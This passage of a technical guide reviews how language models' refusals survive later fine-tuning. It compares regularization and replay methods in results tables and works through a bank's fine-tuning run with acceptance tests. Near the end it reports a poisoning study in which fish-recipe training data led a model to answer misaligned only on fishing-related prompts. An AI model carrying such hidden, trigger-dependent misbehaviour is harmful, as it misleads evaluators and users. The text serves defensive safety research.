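- the rule for stopping, and whether it included a safety limit
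- ASR on a public set of harmful prompts before and after the stage, and the KL divergence per token between the two models on those prompts

A company that discloses S instead of the number of training steps and the batch size protects its secrets fairly well. Readers can work out how much weight decay shrank the weights and roughly how far any weight could have moved, but not how much data the company used.

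Ai2 already publishes nearly everything in the first five lines, though a reader has to collect it from reports, configuration files and code. For a closed model, the last line matters most because outsiders can't rerun the training and would find the coefficients hard to use. They could still interpret a rise in attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 6% during a mathematics stage, whatever software the developer used. The developer needs only two saved checkpoints and a few hundred prompts to measure that change.

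## Planning a fine-tuning run that keeps safety behaviour

A developer who wants refusals to survive later fine-tuning can use regularization, which penalizes changes to the model, or replay, which mixes safety examples into the new training data. Replay is the main alternative to regularization and did better in the fullest comparison of the two, though the best-performing method also included a penalty.

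### Penalties against replay

*Unforgotten Safety* treats lost refusals as a problem in continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The researchers first safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for three epochs on GSM8K, film-review sentiment (SST2) or Python code, using plain SFT and six continual-learning methods:

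- EWC penalizes weight movement. It adds (c/2) × F × (distance moved)² for each weight, where F estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight.
- LwF penalizes changes in the model's last layer of internal activity, measured on the customer's data.
- MagMax merges the safety and task changes after training, keeping the larger change for each weight.
- A-GEM alters updates that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.
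- DER replays stored harmful prompts and penalizes the squared difference between the model's raw output scores (logits) and those of the safe model.
- Refresh Learning replays stored examples and adds a short unlearning step to every batch.

The last three methods store safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. The table shows the results on harmless data, with attack success rate (ASR) averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

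| Method | GSM8K ASR | GSM8K score | SST2 ASR | SST2 score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
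| Refresh | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

All three methods that store safety data kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 2%. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights, protected refusals least on GSM8K and cut the code score by more than half. The other methods' GSM8K scores are too close to rank, because 500 test problems give a margin of error of about 5 points.

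The researchers then made 10% of the customer's data harmful and added three existing defences. SafeInstr mixes in safety examples, Lisa also trains on safety data, and Safe LoRA projects the finished update.

| Method | GSM8K ASR | GSM8K score | SST2 ASR | SST2 score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 76.7% | 22.4% | 78.3% | 94.5% | 86.9% | 20.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 35.5% | 18.3% |
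| A-GEM | 16.6% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 94.6% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 21.4% | 6.4% | 94.7% | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 20.0% | 6.6% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| DER | 2.3% | 20.8% | 5.9% | 94.3% | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.3% |

LwF's three ASRs are identical in the two tables, so one set may be a copying error. When the harmful share of the GSM8K data increased to 20%, LwF's ASR rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. On Mistral-7B, DER again had the lowest ASR (7.1%, against 83.7% for plain SFT). On Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER (0.6% against 4.0%) but also a lower GSM8K score (21.0% against 32.6%).

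LwF and DER both penalize departures from the safe model. LwF measures them on the customer's text, which may contain harmful answers, while DER measures them on safety prompts. DER doesn't use the stored refusals as target answers, so its success is evidence for regularization on safety prompts as much as for replay.

Safety data also worked better than a limit on weights in a different kind of test. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared mixing in alignment data with an L2 penalty towards the starting weights in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. The penalty kept the alignment loss low but left the model worse at the new task. In their theory, mixing reduces task performance only on prompts that appear in both datasets with different answers, whereas a limit on weights limits everything the model learns. They measured loss on general instructions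 rather than refusals.

### Preserving refusals or teaching new ones

Replay can train a model on written refusals or hold it to its earlier behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. They added the same 350 harmful and 150 harmless prompts to every stage. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Refused" is the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest and on the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

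| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral refused, XSTest / hard | Llama ASR | Llama refused, XSTest / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% / 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% / 72.4% |
| Plain SFT | 69.6% | 2.8% / 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% / 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% / 77.2% |
| Matching logits | 46.7% | 7.9% / 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% / 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% / 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% / 72.3% |

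Matching the original logits kept both models close to their original behaviour. This worked well for Llama, which already refused most harmful requests, but Mistral still answered almost half of them. Using written answers made both models safer than before, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Task scores barely differed between the methods.

Regularization can help preserve safety behaviour when the starting model already behaves well. This probably explains DER's good results in *Unforgotten Safety*, where the researchers had just safety-trained the reference model. A model that starts out unsafe needs to be trained on written refusals.

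### One run from start to finish

Suppose a bank has a 7B safety-trained chat model and 15,000 examples of good customer-service replies. It keeps 1,000 for testing and trains on the other 14,000 plus 700 safety prompts. With batches of 64, two epochs take about 460 steps.

| Decision | Starting value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Safety, over-refusal and task tests, then a plain SFT run | Studies |
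| Method | LoRA, rank 16 | Common in studies, but nobody has shown it is best |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ after a 10-step warm-up | Studies; batch size and epochs are illustrative |
| KL penalty | β = 1, on safety prompts only | Studies for the text; β is illustrative |
| Safety prompts | 5% of the task data, half of them harmless | Studies for 5%; limited evidence for the split |
| Checkpoints | Steps 8, 16, 32, 64, 115, 230, 345 and 460 | Illustrative |
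| Acceptance | At most 17 harmful answers to 520 requests | Arithmetic; the 5% ceiling behind it is illustrative |

The baseline tests come first because they show whether the model is worth preserving. The bank should then fine-tune the model once without protection. *CSULoRA* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning damaged safety inconsistently across datasets and settings, so the problem may be small. One reassuring run isn't enough, though, given the variation that Fraser and colleagues found.

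LoRA is unlikely to reduce the bank's accuracy much. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small text classifier with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. When each method had its own learning rate, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. LoRA doesn't reliably protect refusals, but it reduces the computing resources the KL penalty needs. Full fine-tuning would need a lower learning rate, perhaps 5 × 10⁻⁶ (illustrative).

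*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping to that limit isn't enough to preserve safety. The plain GSM8K run in *Unforgotten Safety* had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and ended with an ASR of 66%, though it took about 3,000 steps in batches of five. Kim and colleagues removed much of the damage in their tests by tuning the settings alone, so the bank should test 2 × 10⁻⁵ as well as 5 × 10⁻⁵. It should repeat the comparison after adding safety examples, because Yang and colleagues found that two defences based on such data worked only within a narrow range of learning rates.

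The warm-up matters because a KL penalty has no effect on the first step. *Two to Tango* (2026), which uses such a penalty to select training data, points out that the penalty's gradient is zero while the model and its reference are identical. Qi and colleagues used a 10-step warm-up with a similar constraint to keep the first updates small.

The bank can leave λ and dropout at zero, since there is no evidence that either would help in a run this short.

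### The penalty and the safety examples

The bank computes the KL penalty on safety prompts, using the safe model's own answers. No customer-service example trains the model to answer those prompts differently, so the penalty interferes with the task only through shared weights. β can therefore be higher than 0.1, the value that stopped a model from learning redefined arithmetic when the KL was computed on the task itself. Values of 0.3 and 3 are also worth trying.

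If the baseline attack success rate were high, the bank would need a different loss. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on written refusals for harmful prompts and applies a KL penalty only on harmless ones. This teaches the model new refusals while limiting changes to its other behaviour.

Choosing a public safety dataset carries risks that are easy to miss. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) compared two public datasets against prompts and answers that each model had generated itself. Safety data made up 10% of each mixture. The table shows the average share of harmful answers after five kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

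| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse, probably because some of its "safe" answers are poor. *DataRx* (2026) also found that safety fell as the share of BeaverTails data rose. The bank should therefore generate its own examples and check them with a guard model. Where the model answers a harmful prompt, a KL penalty would preserve the mistake, so those prompts need a written refusal as an ordinary training target. With Llama 3, rewriting such answers cut the share of harmful answers to 0.58%, while discarding them left it at 4.99%.

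The bank may need fewer than 700 prompts. In *Unforgotten Safety*, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that 500 randomly chosen safety examples reduced the attack success rate from about 58% to 8.7%, and carefully chosen ones reduced it to 7.8%.

More safety data isn't always better. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test after GSM8K training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suspect that the extra data add noise. Another possibility is that the most useful examples, the rewritten ones, ran out, since they made up less than 10% of the generated set.

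### Checkpoints, acceptance and the record

At each checkpoint, the bank measures the task score, ASR and refusals of harmless requests, and applies stopping limits it wrote down beforehand. If the two-epoch model fails, a longer run is worth trying once, because the early rise in harmfulness often reversed in tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. They also checked that answers were coherent by using a second model to measure how predictable the text was. Customer-service training could produce stock replies that confuse a safety judge, so staff should read a sample.

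Internal measurements can't replace these tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction of activity associated with refusal. In Mistral, logit matching kept it almost unchanged (cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original) but left ASR at 46.7%. Training on written answers changed it much more (0.72) and brought ASR down to 1.0%.

For the final test, the bank uses prompts that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. It accepts the model if all of these hold:

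- It gives no more than 17 harmful answers to 520 requests.
- Its refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts is no more than 5 points above the baseline. If the baseline is near 8%, a smaller rise could easily be chance.
- It gives no harmful answers to 200 requests written like real customer messages, including some for the bank scam text. That would put the true rate below about 1.5%.
- Its task score is within 2 points of the plain run's (illustrative).

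The one model that the bank will release must meet these limits itself, even if the average across seeds meets them. Repeated seeds are for comparing settings.

The record should include the starting checkpoint, the reference model, every training setting, the software versions, the safety prompts and the results of failed runs. The bank should also keep the model's full answers from the final test so it can rescore them if the judge proves unreliable.

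### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fade within a few dozen steps | Learning rate too high, no warm-up, or task answers that all open with "Happy to help" | Halve the rate and vary the openings |
| The model doesn't learn the task | Learning rate too low, or a KL penalty on task text that contradicts the reference | Move the KL to safety prompts, then lower β |
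| The model refuses harmless requests | Too many refusals in the mix, or a reference that already refused too much | Add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers |
| Safety holds on familiar prompts only | Safety examples too uniform, or harmful examples hidden in the task data | Test harmful requests in the style of the task data |

The advice to include look-alikes, harmless prompts that seem hostile, has reasonable support. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) added one for each harmful prompt. In an 8B model, refusals of ordinary harmless requests fell from 32–36% to 14–17%, while the attack success rate rose by 3 to 5 points. Raising the share of harmless prompts from 30% to 50% had a similar but smaller effect in two Mistral runs by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. The wording of the safety answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer false refusals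 when the training answers gave reasons without a refusal statement, across training sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

General data can also become too scarce during safety training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the development of a Brazilian Portuguese model, during which many refusals were added without more general examples. The general share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, though it was measured on only 34 prompts.

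The last symptom, misalignment that appears only on prompts resembling the harmful training data, is the easiest to miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned. If a bank's training data contained a few fraudulent replies, its model could likewise fail only on messages about accounts and payments.

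### Who controls which setting

| Party | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Pretraining and safety training, including λ, β, dropout and stopping | Training by anyone who downloads the weights |
| Fine-tuning service | The loss, the learning rate, added safety data and release tests | What the customer uploads |
| Customer of a service | The training data and the few settings on offer | The loss and the reference model |
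| Anyone with the weights | Every later training choice | The safety training already in the model |

A developer can choose methods for its own training stages that do less damage to what the model has already learned. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and reduced their reasoning ability less. A developer can also use a method such as FRPO to help refusals survive later fine-tuning.

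A fine-tuning service has the most control over later fine-tuning. It can apply a KL penalty to every customer's run, mix in safety data and decline to host a model that fails its tests. Kaczér and colleagues favour mixing in selected data to counter emergent misalignment.

Replay is more practical for customers of hosted services, who usually can't add a term to the loss but can put safety examples in the file they upload. Developers could make this easier by publishing their safety data. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 came with its training data.

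Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can only recommend settings, which a bank may follow and a scammer will ignore.
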